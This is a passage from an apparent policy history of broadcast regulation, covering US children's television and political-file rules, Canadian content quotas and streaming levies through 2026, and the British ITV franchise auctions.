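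The duty to upload records of political advertising is exact, each upload carries a time stamp, and people outside the FCC want the information. A candidate can check what an opponent paid for the same kind of airtime, and a reporter can find out who is funding a campaign. When FCC staff found that many radio stations were uploading records late, they settled the cases in batches. Six large radio companies, including iHeartMedia and Cumulus, signed agreements in July 2020 that required them to train staff and report on their compliance. The FCC imposed no fines, citing the pandemic, and many smaller owners accepted similar terms when they sought renewal. The penalties were slight, but the stations had little to gain by resisting. The main weakness was timing, because a record uploaded after the election comes too late to help the losing candidate.

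### The Gore Commission

Digital television gave the government a chance to reconsider what it asked of broadcasters. Congress let each existing station use a second channel, free of charge, while it converted from analogue. On that channel a station could send one high-definition picture or up to five standard ones, which is called multicasting. In 1997 President Clinton set up a committee to recommend what the public should receive in return. The committee reported to Vice President Gore and became known as the Gore Commission. Its 22 members included Leslie Moonves, the president of CBS, and Peggy Charren, the founder of the campaign group Action for Children's Television.

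The *Final Report* (1998) of the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Television Broadcasters recommended that the FCC set minimum standards in five areas: finding out a community's needs, reporting to the public, public service announcements, public affairs programmes and captions for deaf viewers. The first would have brought back a form of ascertainment. But members could not agree on amounts. A working group had suggested numbers in *Minimum Public Interest Requirements for Digital Television Stations*, including at least two hours of local programmes a week, to be phased in. Many members thought a standard without a figure would be unenforceable. Several broadcasters objected that quotas did not suit stations as different as those in New York and rural Montana.

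The committee also considered letting stations pay instead of meeting their public interest duties themselves. Its appendix, *Innovative Approaches to Public Interest Responsibilities*, borrows the idea from pollution permits, which let a factory that can cut emissions cheaply sell its spare allowance to one that cannot. Under "pay or play", a station that was bad at making public affairs programmes could pay a better one to make them. This might produce more good programmes for the same money. But pollution trading can leave one neighbourhood with very dirty air, and viewers whose local stations all chose to pay might get no local public affairs programmes. Some members also disliked letting a broadcaster pay to avoid a public duty.

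Other options included auctioning the frequencies, charging a fee that would fund public broadcasting, and requiring only that stations disclose what they did. Henry Geller, the FCC's former general counsel, long favoured the fee because he thought the attempt to make broadcasters follow rules had failed. Collecting a fee is far easier than defining good service, but this option depends on Congress spending the money as promised. The committee did not choose among these general models. It did propose, for multicasting only, that a station earning extra revenue should pay a fee, give up a channel for public purposes or contribute something of equal value after a two-year grace period.

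In *Soft Gore report will be price of consensus with commercial TV*, Behrens (1998) predicted a weak report because the chairmen wanted the broadcasters' agreement. Some broadcasters still dissented from many of the recommendations, and said in a separate statement to the committee that they saw no scarcity of electronic outlets. According to *Current*, Gore regretted that a few members had blocked a call for compulsory free airtime for candidates.

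The FCC opened an inquiry in December 1999, but seven years after the report it had yet to act on the recommendations, according to the Benton Foundation, a non-profit that tracked their progress. In 2007 the agency adopted a detailed disclosure form for television, but the form never took effect. The committee's late start probably hurt its chances. The FCC had assigned the digital channels in April 1997, before the members first met, so the government was asking broadcasters to accept duties in return for channels they already had.

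One duty that carried over to digital television was educational programming for children. The FCC's *Children's TV Requests for Preemption Flexibility* records that in 2004 the agency increased the hours of educational programmes it expected from stations that multicast. This was fairly easy to do because the duty was already set in hours.

### From cartoons to a three-hour guideline

The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising in children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. It also required the FCC to consider, when deciding whether to renew a licence, whether the station had served children's "educational and informational needs", including through programmes designed for the purpose. At first, there was no minimum number of these programmes.

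Stations took advantage of this. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined renewal applications and found that stations had listed as educational the cartoons *G.I. Joe*, based on toy soldiers, and *The Jetsons*, about a family in the future, which supposedly taught children about life in the twenty-first century. In *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the FCC concluded that some stations were showing very little educational television and others were claiming credit for programmes that no reasonable person would call educational.

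In response, the FCC defined a "core" programme as one that had education as a significant purpose, lasted at least 30 minutes, ran every week at a regular time between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and was labelled on the air. If a station broadcast three hours of core programmes a week, FCC staff could approve the educational programming part of its renewal. They could also approve a station that broadcast somewhat less but demonstrated an equal commitment in other ways. Other stations had to persuade the commissioners. The agency had scrapped the same kind of threshold for other programmes in the 1980s.

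There was a strong economic argument for holding every station to the same figure. Advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend, but children's audiences are small, and educational programmes divide them further by age. A station that took the duty seriously therefore lost revenue to rivals that did not. Commissioner Quello thought three hours reasonable but worried about the precedent for free speech (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, 1996).

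The largest penalty came in 2007. Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, had counted episodes of *Cómplices al rescate*, a serial about twin girls who swap identities, towards the three hours. The United Church of Christ, which had fought the WLBT case four decades earlier, objected to a licence renewal. Univision agreed to pay $24 million, then a record for the FCC. The company needed the agency's approval to be sold to a group of investors, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly rather than argue at length over whether the serial was educational.

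In 2019 the FCC relaxed the guideline, reasoning that children had moved to cable and online video. Stations could meet it with 156 hours a year, still an average of three a week, but up to 52 of those hours could be specials or short items. Programmes could air from 6 a.m., and stations could move some regular ones to a secondary channel. The FCC also made reports annual and dropped the extra hours expected of stations that multicast.

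### What stations did with the three hours

The three-hour guideline raised the minimum. Broadcasters had put their average at two hours a week in 1990, under a looser idea of what counted, and some stations were still below that in 1996. When the FCC reviewed the reports for 1997 to 1999, it found that stations were complying with the guideline. HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000) describes the sample as 130 commercial stations, more than a tenth of the total. The FCC was relying on the stations' own descriptions, but parents and campaigners could now read the same reports, see the label on the screen and challenge a particular programme.

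Judging quality took much more work. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* describes a 2008 study that Barbara Wilson and Dale Kunkel led for Children Now, an advocacy group. They randomly picked three episodes of each of the 30 educational programmes that commercial stations showed most widely in 24 television markets. Trained students marked every episode from 0 to 2 on six criteria. They rated 13 per cent as highly educational, with 11 or 12 points, and 23 per cent as minimally educational, with 6 or fewer. These labels are demanding, since an episode with the middle mark on every criterion fell into the lowest group. Most programmes were therefore neither excellent nor fraudulent. But Youth Today's *Children Now* reports that the highly educational share had fallen by more than half in a decade.

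The study's scheduling figures do not depend on judgements about quality. Fifty-nine per cent of stations offered exactly the three-hour minimum, only 3 per cent offered more than four hours, and three-quarters aired all of it at weekends. Children Now conceded that broadcasters were obeying "the letter" of the law, according to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*.

The FCC had chosen a rule that it could apply without judging each programme. It hoped that labels would help parents press for better programmes, so that officials would seldom have to decide what was educational. This protected stations from official judgements of quality, but left them free to look for the cheapest programmes that qualified. In 2011 ABC filled its Saturday mornings with shows about wildlife, travel and the sea, aimed at viewers aged 13 to 16. These shows counted towards the three-hour requirement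 but were exempt from the advertising limits, which cover only programmes for children aged 12 and under.

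## Canadian content rules from broadcast quotas to streaming levies, 1959 to 2026

Canadian broadcasters have had to meet quotas for Canadian programmes for more than sixty years. Most Canadians live within reach of American stations, and a Canadian station can buy an American drama for a small fraction of the cost of making one, so private broadcasters had good reason to fill their evenings with imports. The worry about American influence is older than television. broadcasting-history.ca's *The History of Canadian Broadcast Regulation* describes how the Canadian Radio League, a lobby group, campaigned for public broadcasting in 1930 under the slogan "Canadian radio is for Canadians."

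Canadian content means programmes or music that meet official criteria for counting as Canadian. Regulators have required broadcasters to make it a minimum share of what they air, to spend a minimum amount on it, or both. The FCC set such precise numerical requirements for only a few subjects, such as children's television.

### Counting programmes and songs

In 1959 the Board of Broadcast Governors, which then regulated broadcasting, announced the first television quotas. Canadian programmes had to fill 45 per cent of a station's schedule from April 1961 and 55 per cent a year later. The board defined Canadian programmes loosely enough that foreign events of general interest to Canadians, such as baseball's World Series, could count.

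The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) took over in 1968. It required private television stations' programming to be 60 per cent Canadian over the whole day and 50 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight. Since 1984 it has used a points system to decide which programmes count as Canadian. Points depend on whether Canadians perform key creative functions (CRTC, 2003). In a drama, a Canadian director and a Canadian writer earned two points each, while the two lead performers, the designer, the cinematographer, the composer and the editor earned one each. A programme generally needed six points out of ten, a Canadian producer, and most of its spending in Canada.

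Officials could check all of this from contracts and accounts without watching the programme. The disadvantage was that the points depended on who made a programme, regardless of its subject. A police drama set in an unnamed American city could qualify, while *The Handmaid's Tale* did not, because an American company made it, even though it was filmed in Ontario and based on a novel by the Canadian writer Margaret Atwood.

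Radio quotas followed in January 1971. At least 30 per cent of the music on AM stations between 6 a.m. and midnight had to be Canadian. A song qualified if it passed two of four tests, known as MAPL for music, artist, performance and lyrics. In 1991 one of the year's biggest hits, sung by the Canadian star Bryan Adams, did not qualify.

| Test | What a song needed | "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You" |
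|---|---|---|
| Music | A Canadian composed all of it | No: Adams wrote it with two foreigners |
| Artist | A Canadian is the main performer | Yes |
| Performance | Recorded entirely in Canada, or performed and broadcast live there | No: Adams recorded it in London |
| Lyrics | A Canadian wrote all of them | No: Adams shared the credit |

Anne Murray's "Snowbird", a hit in 1970, passes all four tests. Adams complained loudly about his one point out of four, and in 1993 the CRTC added a rule for collaborations. A Canadian with at least half the credit for both music and lyrics could now earn one point for them. The test remained mechanical, so CRTC staff still did not have to decide how Canadian a song sounded.

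### Conditions written for one broadcaster

Quotas applied to every station, but the CRTC could also impose a duty on a single licence holder. The Broadcasting Act of 1968 let it issue a licence for up to five years on conditions "related to the circumstances of the licensee". A broadcaster seeking renewal filed its record and its plans, and the CRTC announced a public hearing where unions, producers and viewers could comment. In the decision the CRTC then published, anything labelled a "condition of licence" was binding, while an "expectation" was strong guidance but not binding.

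Hints and promises did not produce much drama. *The Story So Far* (2009), a history that the law firm McCarthy Tétrault wrote for unions and producers, gives the example of Global, a private television company that proposed three hours a week of locally produced drama in prime time. At its 1981 hearing, Global said that the proposal depended on factors outside its control and that it could not fulfil it.

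CTV, the main private network, was good at news and sport but made little drama. The CRTC said in 1973 that it would like more, and in 1976 that it expected the network to correct the absence of a weekly Canadian drama. In 1979 it renewed CTV's licence for three years on condition that the network present 26 hours of original new Canadian drama in 1980–81 and 39 hours, or 45 minutes a week, in 1981–82.

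CTV challenged the condition in the Federal Court of Appeal. In *CTV Television Network Limited v. Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission* (1980), it argued that the regulator could control programmes only through general rules for all stations, and that the condition interfered with freedom of expression. Chief Justice Thurlow rejected both arguments, writing that the law allowed conditions for individual broadcasters and that this one did not restrict what a drama could express. But he set the condition aside because the CRTC had not warned CTV that it was considering a fixed number of hours. The CRTC appealed, and in 1982 the Supreme Court of Canada restored the condition.

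Outside groups that joined the case as respondents included the actors' and writers' union ACTRA, a council of filmmakers, several church bodies and a national women's organisation. ACTRA's members would get work if CTV obeyed, so they had a financial reason to watch the network closely. American viewers who wanted better local programmes rarely had such an ally. But the interest of a union or a producer is not the same as the public's, and people who make drama for a living will naturally tell the regulator that the country needs more of it.

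### Quotas met when few people were watching

CTV delivered the required hours of drama, but mostly outside the peak viewing periods for which the CRTC's 1979 decision had said the dramas should be intended. Thurlow had read the condition as covering only the number of hours.

The general evening quota allowed the same tactic. Half of the six hours from 6 p.m. to midnight had to be Canadian. A station with an hour of news at six and another at eleven needed only one more hour, which it could fill with a cheap Canadian show at seven. That left the three hours from eight to eleven, when most people were watching, for American series. These were especially profitable because when a Canadian and an American station showed the same programme at once, cable companies had to replace the American signal with the Canadian one, including its advertisements.

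In 1987 the CRTC required CTV, under its licence, to broadcast an average of 2.5 hours a week of regular Canadian drama, rising to 4.5 hours by 1991–92. No more than one of those hours could air in the early evening, before 8 p.m. Creators' groups had asked for more, and the CRTC (1987) recorded that ACTRA and the Canadian Film and Television Association wanted a short renewal so they could return sooner to check on the network.

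CTV missed the drama condition in the last year of that term, and the CRTC enforced it in 1994 by granting only a short renewal. But the regulator also accepted part of the network's case that regular drama cost too much. The new minimum for regular drama started at three hours a week, down from 4.5, though all of it now had to air in peak hours. CTV also had to provide 48 hours a year of films and mini-series, twice the earlier minimum.

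Radio stations used a similar tactic, playing Canadian songs late in the evening or early in the morning, in what people in the business called "beaver hours". A station that played 12 songs an hour needed about 65 Canadian ones in an 18-hour day. It could reach that total by making one song in five Canadian during the day, when its audience was largest, and one in two after 6 p.m.

The 1971 rule told stations to spread Canadian songs in a reasonable manner but let them decide what was reasonable. In its 1998 radio policy, the CRTC instead raised the quota for popular music to 35 per cent and required stations to meet it separately between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. To check compliance, officials could ask a station for recordings and song lists from a particular week. Stations that fell short usually received a shorter licence, as the American station WABG in Mississippi also did in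 2026.

### Hours or money

Even in peak time, an hours quota gives broadcasters a reason to air the cheapest programmes that qualify. By the early 1980s the CRTC had concluded that it also needed to regulate budgets. It started with pay television in 1982 and turned to Global in 1986. Global had forecast that by 1991 it would spend 20.3 per cent of its revenue on Canadian programmes and 29.6 per cent on foreign ones. Its new conditions included airing at least 200 hours a year of new Canadian drama, music, documentaries and similar programmes, and spending at least $5 million a year on them (sums in this section are in Canadian dollars).

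In 1989 the CRTC tied most large stations' minimum spending on Canadian programs to their advertising revenue. Each year's minimum rose or fell by the average percentage change in revenue over three years. If a station had to spend $10 million and its revenue had grown by 6, 3 and 0 per cent, its next minimum was $10.3 million. Later versions of the rule let a broadcaster underspend by up to 5 per cent in one year if it made up the difference in the next.

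A spending requirement gives a broadcaster a reason to make Canadian programmes that people will watch, since it has to spend the money on them anyway. But spending is harder to verify than a schedule, and in 1993 the CRTC issued two notices on which expenses counted, partly to prevent double counting. An expensive programme can also be bad, and a broadcaster can meet a general spending minimum with news and hockey. The CRTC therefore required CTV and Global to spend money specifically on entertainment programmes and to show them in good time slots.

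In 1995 the CRTC let most other large stations choose between a minimum level of spending on Canadian programs and a quota of evening hours for Canadian drama, music and variety. Global asked for the same choice the next year and said it would pick the quota, but the CRTC refused. Global's preference suggests that the quota would have cost it less than the spending minimum.

In 1999, the CRTC abolished the spending conditions for conventional private stations, effective September 2000. It argued that the conditions were complex and applied unevenly, and that competition would make broadcasters invest in good programmes. The FCC had reasoned similarly when it deregulated radio and television in the 1980s. In place of the spending conditions, large Canadian groups had to broadcast eight hours a week of "priority" programmes between 7 and 11 p.m. These included drama, but also variety shows,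 regional programmes and entertainment magazines, which cost far less and could consist of Hollywood gossip.

The first row of the table below comes from The Wire Report's *Canadians continuing to watch Canadian programs, according to new CRTC report* (2000) and covers private conventional stations. The other rows come from McCarthy Tétrault and cover only the English-language private conventional stations.

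| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly prime-time viewing of Canadian drama and comedy | 2.3 million hours (1994) | 4 million hours (1999) |
| Spending on Canadian drama, in 1999 dollars | $51.5 million (1999) | $53.9 million (2003) |
| Spending on foreign drama, in 1999 dollars | $304.5 million (1999) | $376.2 million (2003) |
| Canadian share of programme spending | 50 per cent (1999) | 40 per cent (2006) |
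| Spending on all Canadian programmes | $366.8 million (1999) | $449.3 million (2008) |
| Spending on all foreign programmes | Almost the same as Canadian (1999) | $739.7 million (2008) |

Viewing of Canadian drama had grown while the spending conditions were in force. After they ended, spending on it stayed at around 3.7 per cent of advertising revenue until 2003, while broadcasters put their extra money into American series. In 2008, foreign spending was about 1.6 times Canadian spending in the dollars that broadcasters paid. McCarthy Tétrault also gives a ratio of 2.8, which adjusts for the stronger Canadian dollar that made American programmes cheaper to buy.

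Independent producers felt the change sooner. The Wire Report's *Concerted industry effort needed to overcome drama shortage* (2003) cites a 23 per cent fall in spending on English-language fiction in the year to March 2002. The CRTC's policy was not the only cause. A witness told MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that European broadcasters had adopted their own quotas at about the same time. Canadian producers had relied on advance sales to Europe for the last 10 or 15 per cent of a budget, and those sales disappeared.

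Pay and specialty channels offer a rough comparison, because they kept their spending conditions. According to the Writers Guild of Canada's *Achieving greater support for Canadian programming within a group-based approach* (2018), the channels' spending on Canadian programmes rose steadily with their revenue. The guild's members benefit from such spending, and the channels could afford it more easily because they were growing fast. Still, conventional stations' revenue also grew for much of the period, and most of the increase went to foreign programmes.

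From 2004 the CRTC tried rewarding broadcasters with extra advertising minutes if they spent more on Canadian drama. It aimed to raise such spending from 4 to 6 per cent of revenue in five years, but spending fell. In 2007 the CRTC abandoned the scheme by phasing out the limit on advertising, which let broadcasters sell more advertising without spending more on drama. It said it expected them to put some of the new revenue into Canadian programmes, but did not make this a condition.

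In March 2010 the CRTC brought back spending requirements, with a policy that treated all the English-language channels in a large company as one group (CRTC, 2010). The basic requirement was to spend 30 per cent of the group's revenue on Canadian programmes, including 5 per cent on "programmes of national interest", mainly drama and documentaries. A group could move money between its channels, so it could make one expensive series for several of them, whereas an hours quota would have pushed each channel to fill its own schedule.

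When the CRTC renewed the large groups' licences in May 2017, it set the national interest minimum at 5 per cent for all the English-language groups. Unions and producers protested that some groups had been spending much more than that. In August the federal cabinet used its legal power to send the decisions back to the CRTC. A year later the CRTC raised the minimum to 8.5 per cent for Corus, which by then owned Global, and 7.5 per cent for Bell, the owner of CTV. Rogers, the third group, stayed at 5 per cent.

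Cabinet had used its powers over broadcasting licences before. The Governor in Council's *Order Setting Aside Amendments to Certain Broadcasting Licences* (1982) concerned the new pay-television services, five of which had a spending condition. Such interventions are political, but they follow a formal process. Ministers have to sign a public order, and the CRTC held a new proceeding in 2017 and 2018 before it changed the spending requirements.

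### The refusal to renew CHOI-FM

CHOI-FM in Quebec City, owned by Genex Communications, is the best-known station that the CRTC tried to close, and it had no particular problem with Canadian music. It was popular for its rock music and its abusive talk show hosts. CWA-SCA Canada (2004), a media workers' union, reported that the CRTC had received 92 complaints about the station since 1997, many of them about offensive comments by the host Jean-François Fillion.

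The CRTC had tried a milder penalty first. In 2002 it renewed the licence for only two years and added a code of conduct as a condition. The complaints continued. After a public hearing in February 2004, the CRTC (2004) refused in July to renew the licence. On the same day it invited applications for a new French-language station in the city.

Thousands of listeners marched in protest. Canadian Journalists for Free Expression wrote to the CRTC's chairman that the decision affected 380,000 listeners and diminished the space for free expression. People whom the station attacked could sue instead, as in the American case against Robert Shuler. One of them, the television presenter Sophie Chiasson, won $340,000 in 2005 from Fillion and others, including the station's owner. But CHOI had known exactly what the CRTC objected to and had two years to stop.

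Genex challenged the refusal as unlawful, but the Federal Court of Appeal (2005) sided with the CRTC. The station stayed on the air during the appeals, and in 2006 the CRTC let RNC Media take it over. It kept its format and much of its audience. The outcome penalised the owner for the breach without depriving listeners of their station, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit achieved in Mississippi when it removed WLBT's owner.

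The CRTC also treated the two kinds of duty very differently in this case. A broadcaster that aired too little Canadian music or drama could correct the figure, and a short-term licence gave it a deadline. No one could set a comparable target for making a talk show less offensive.

### Whether the quota built a music industry

Supporters of the radio quota point to the sequence of events. In the 1960s most of Canada's ambitious musicians left for the United States, and Canadian stations waited for a song to succeed there before they played it. After 1971 programme directors needed records that qualified, which created a market for local studios, labels and producers. In 1982 stations helped set up FACTOR, a fund for Canadian recordings, and many later had to contribute to such funds. Canada went on to produce many international stars.

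The sequence does not prove much by itself. The Guess Who reached number one in the United States in May 1970, months before the quota, and Joni Mitchell, Neil Young and Leonard Cohen were already famous. The baby boom had enlarged the market for records everywhere. Grants, cheaper recording equipment and the music video channel MuchMusic all helped later artists. In Quebec, where the quota for French-language songs reached 65 per cent, the language itself protected local singers from American competition, as did local television by making them celebrities.

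Adams argued that the system encouraged mediocrity. Economists also object that a station can meet its quota by repeating a few established Canadian hits and never playing a new band. *Pop Internationalism* (2013), a study of pop charts in 22 countries by Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel, found that listeners' preference for domestic music had grown sharply. They thought airplay quotas might explain part of the increase. But countries without strict quotas saw it too, so it is hard to say how much of Canada's success the rule produced. The rule very probably got more Canadian records played, which was its direct purpose.

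### Duties without a licence

The quotas depended on licences, which streaming services did not need because the CRTC had exempted internet broadcasting from licensing in 1999. By the 2010s Netflix, Spotify and YouTube were drawing audiences away from stations that still had quotas to meet. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Reboot Canadian Content Policy For A Digital Age* called this a "slow bleed" and described the prime-time quotas as outdated. The CRTC dropped its daytime television quota in 2015 but kept the evening one.

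Parliament extended the duties to foreign online services through the Online Streaming Act, in force since 27 April 2023. The Act brought these services under the Broadcasting Act but did not require them to apply for a licence. Larger ones must instead register with the CRTC, a simpler step also discussed as an alternative to licensing AI. Section 9.1 of the Broadcasting Act lets the CRTC issue orders that set conditions on how a service operates, and section 11.1 lets it order spending on Canadian programmes. A company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $15 million for a later one.

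Netflix has no broadcast licence, so the CRTC cannot threaten to refuse renewal. CTV's licence also came with a protected frequency, a place on cable systems and the right to have its advertisements replace American ones. A streaming service has no such privileges to lose, so the CRTC has to rely on fines and the courts.

In June 2024 the CRTC ordered the larger foreign services to pay a "base contribution" of 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue. The CRTC (2024) completed the details in August. Services with at least $25 million in Canadian revenue and no ties to a Canadian broadcaster had to pay, which made the smallest payment $1.25 million. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor and longstanding critic of the Act, explains in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* that video services owed 2 per cent to the Canada Media Fund, which finances television, 1.5 per cent to local news, and 1.5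 per cent to Indigenous and independent production. Music services had a similar list of recipients, headed by FACTOR and its French-language counterpart, Musicaction.

Amazon, Apple, Spotify and the Motion Picture Association–Canada, which represents the big studios, obtained permission on 16 December 2024 to appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal. The studios objected particularly to paying for local news, which most of them do not make. A week later, a judge suspended the disputed payments until the court ruled. According to CFJC Today's *Court hits pause on global streamers’ upcoming Canadian content payments*, Amazon, Apple and Spotify had argued that they could not recover the money if they paid and then won.

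Meanwhile the CRTC rewrote the definition of a Canadian programme, replacing the minimum of six points with a threshold of 60 per cent of the points available (CRTC, November 2025). This mainly helps small productions. A documentary with only five points available previously had to earn all five, but would now need three to meet the threshold. The CRTC also added jobs such as showrunner and special effects director to those that earn points, and introduced bonus points for programmes based on Canadian books or featuring recognisable Canadian characters. Canadians must keep a minimum share of the copyright. Humans must fill the key creative positions, although they may use AI as a tool.

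The new policy gave Apple an argument against the base contribution. The CRTC had written that defining Canadian programmes was "a necessary step before establishing financial or policy measures" to support them, but it had imposed the base contribution more than a year before it took that step. Hathout reports in *Apple trying to use CRTC CanCon decision against regulator* that Apple sent the CRTC's sentence to the judges.

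On 21 May 2026 the CRTC increased the spending requirement for foreign video services to 15 per cent of their Canadian revenue, including the 5 per cent base contribution (CRTC, 2026). Canadian broadcasting groups would have to spend 25 per cent, down from between 30 and 45 per cent. The largest companies would also have to put at least 30 per cent of their required spending into partnerships in which Canadians held most of the copyright. The CRTC still had to write individual orders before any of this took effect.

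### The government's reversal in 2026

The Motion Picture Association asked cabinet to reconsider the CRTC's policy of increasing streamers' financial contributions, and the US ambassador called for Canada to rescind it. On 3 June, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* that the government would direct the CRTC to back down and would give the sector $600 million of public money instead. Canada was then trying to renew its trade agreement with the United States. When asked whether this was another concession, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government had been looking at what the policy would cost Canadians.

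At first it was unclear whether the base contribution would survive. In *Starting Over*, Geist (2026) described a letter of 17 July in which a government lawyer told the Federal Court of Appeal that the government intended to eliminate it too. If the payments ended, the court might never decide whether the CRTC had the authority to impose them. Geist also doubted that cabinet could use a policy direction, which is meant for broad guidance, to cancel a specific decision by an independent regulator.

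The trade talks collapsed in August anyway. Carney said the Americans had pressed Canada over discoverability rules, which are meant to make Canadian programmes easy to find on streaming services. The CRTC said it would continue to work on those rules (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). But the plan to drop the payments did not change, as another court filing confirmed in September (Legree, 2026, *‘Nothing further to report’*). The timing makes American pressure a likely reason for the reversal in June, but the government's refusal to restore the payments after the talks failed suggests it had other reasons, such as the cost to subscribers.

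By then the streamers had stopped paying. The accounting firm that handled the payments told the funds to expect no new transfers by the 31 August deadline, according to *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* (Legree, 2026). Three weeks later, a parliamentary committee dominated by the governing Liberals urged the government to keep the payments mandatory.

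The government published its plan for the $600 million in November, with nearly the same recipients as the CRTC had chosen. Some will receive far more than the streaming services would have paid. The Canada Media Fund gets $213.4 million, against about $56 million expected from the base contribution. Under the original rules it might have received only $14 million, because services could redirect three-quarters of that contribution to their own Canadian programmes. The Indigenous Screen Office gets $51 million instead of an estimated $14 million. Producers and musicians are better off for now, at taxpayers' expense.

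The arrangement lasts only until March 2027. Policy Options' *Weighing Ottawa's $600-million alternative to the Netflix tax* (2026) warns that public funding exposes Canadian content to decisions in Ottawa. A levy is also exposed to them, as the events of June showed, but unlike a grant, it doesn't need to be renewed.

The Online Streaming Act remains in force. By 10 November the government had not published the direction it had promised the CRTC five months earlier. The culture minister, Marc Miller, insisted that month that streaming services would eventually have to contribute, but would not say when. The Canadian Press' *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that Carney had called a tax on big technology companies unnecessary, and that his office did not answer when asked whether the services would have to pay in future years.

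## British television franchises and the value of the licence, 1954 to 2024

For decades, British officials had a valuable licence to withhold, unlike Canadian officials dealing with streaming services. From 1955 they controlled Britain's only television channel that carried advertising, and companies would promise a great deal for the right to broadcast on it.

Britain's experience helps to test the idea that a company will accept public interest duties as long as the privileges of its licence are worth more than the duties cost. Once the privileges are worth less, the company can make more money by giving the licence back, so the regulator has to reduce the duties, add privileges or find somebody else to pay.

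### Companies the regulator could replace

The Television Act 1954 ended the BBC's monopoly and created the Independent Television Authority. The authority divided the country into regions and gave a company in each a fixed-term contract, or franchise, to supply programmes and sell advertising. The companies shared their best programmes through a network, ITV. The authority owned the transmitters and was legally the broadcaster, so it could replace a company without closing the channel.

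The contracts soon became very profitable. Roy Thomson, who ran the Scottish service, compared his to a licence to print money. From 1964 the government took some of the profits through a levy. The authority also expected the companies to spend some of their profits on regional, religious and current affairs programmes that earned them little.

The authority, by then called the Independent Broadcasting Authority (IBA), used its power to replace companies most dramatically in 1980. It invited competing applications for every region, and on 28 December it announced that Southern Television and Westward Television would lose their contracts at the end of 1981. Westward had been through a boardroom feud. Southern had committed no serious offence, but the IBA preferred the plans of a newcomer, TVS. The IBA let ATV keep the Midlands only if it brought in local shareholders, built studios in the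 East Midlands and changed its name. ATV became Central. In the United States, competing applicants had almost never displaced an existing television station.

The IBA gave losing applicants very little explanation and could not be sure that winners would keep their promises. TV-am won a new national breakfast contract by promising serious journalism, which its founders called a "mission to explain". It went on air in February 1983, lost viewers to the BBC and within months was relying on a puppet rat to win them back. The IBA tolerated this because TV-am was close to bankruptcy and could not have paid for the programmes it had promised.

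### The auction of 1991

Margaret Thatcher's government thought the ITV companies were overstaffed and that the IBA chose among them using unclear criteria. The Broadcasting Act 1990 replaced the IBA with the Independent Television Commission (ITC) and required it to award 15 regional licences and one breakfast licence largely on price.

Applicants had until 15 May 1991 to submit their programme plans, a business plan and a sealed cash bid, which was the sum they would pay the Treasury every year, adjusted for inflation. Winners would also pay a percentage of their revenue that the ITC had fixed in advance for each licence. Staff first judged the programme plans against a quality threshold, and according to the ITC's report for 1991, they did so without seeing the bids. The ITC also had to be satisfied that an applicant could afford to maintain its service for the full ten years. The licence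 then went to the highest remaining bidder. The ITC could choose a lower bidder in "exceptional circumstances", such as when that bidder's programmes promised to be far better, but it never did so.

The table gives some of the annual bids, rounded from the ITC's figures and The Media Leader's *TV Franchise Winners*.

| Licence | Winner | Main loser | Why the loser failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London weekdays | Carlton, £43 million | Thames, £33 million | Outbid |
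| Breakfast | Sunrise, £35 million | TV-am, £14 million | Outbid |
| South and south-east England | Meridian, £37 million | TVS, £60 million | The ITC doubted that it could afford its bid |
| South-west England | Westcountry, £8 million | TSW, £16 million | The same |
| North-west England | Granada, £9 million | North West Television, £35 million | Below the quality threshold |
| Midlands | Central, £2,000 | None | |

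Thames, TV-am, TVS and TSW all lost their ITV contracts. TSW went to court, but eight of the nine judges who heard the case at its various stages sided with the ITC. The checks on quality and finances mattered a great deal, since eight of the 13 licences with more than one applicant went to someone other than the highest bidder.

The winning bids depended much more on competition than on what each region was worth. Central had no rival in the Midlands, one of the richest regions. The Media Leader's *Franchise Bidders' Promises* pointed out that the three unopposed companies could have bid as little as £1,000. Central also owed the Treasury 11 per cent of its qualifying revenue, so its licence cost more than its bid alone suggests. Yorkshire Television faced two rivals and bid £37.7 million for a smaller region. Granada risked a low bid and won because its opponent's programme and business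 plans were not good enough.

Thames passed the quality test but lost its licence because Carlton offered £10 million a year more. Some people in the industry suspected a political motive, because in 1988 Thames had broadcast *Death on the Rock*, which questioned the army's killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar, after the IBA refused the foreign secretary's request to postpone it. The auction did put Thames at risk. However, TV-am also passed the quality test and was outbid, although Thatcher admired its chief executive and wrote to tell him she was heartbroken.

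### Programmes after the auction

Critics of the auction warned that payments to the Treasury would reduce spending on programmes. The 16 winning bids totalled about £232 million a year, when advertising on ITV and Channel 4 together brought in about £1.67 billion. But a company maximising its profits has the same reason to drop an unpopular documentary whether it owes the Treasury £2,000 or £40 million. On that argument, the duties in a licence should affect the schedule more than its price does, though a company left short of cash by its payments may take fewer risks.

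It is unclear from ITV's programmes whether the 1991 licence auction made them worse. Carlton did not continue Thames's current affairs series *This Week*, and Granada's *World in Action* ended in 1998. Yet Thames survived as a producer and went on making the police drama *The Bill* for ITV. Comparing Yorkshire, which had bid heavily, with Central, which had not, is of limited use because both showed the same network programmes for most of the evening. The auction's effects are also hard to separate from other changes at the time. Channel 4 began selling its own advertising in 1993, which ended ITV's monopoly, and satellite television was growing quickly.

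The ITC could still insist on a costly duty. In 1999 it let ITV move its ten o'clock news to make room for films and drama, but the new bulletins lost viewers. The ITC then pressed a reluctant ITV to bring back *News at Ten*, which returned in January 2001.

### ITV threatens to leave

Ofcom took over from the ITC at the end of 2003. Soon afterwards, Carlton and Granada merged to form ITV plc, which held all the regional licences in England and Wales. In 2005 Ofcom cut the company's licence payments by more than half, so the Treasury absorbed much of the early fall in the licences' value.

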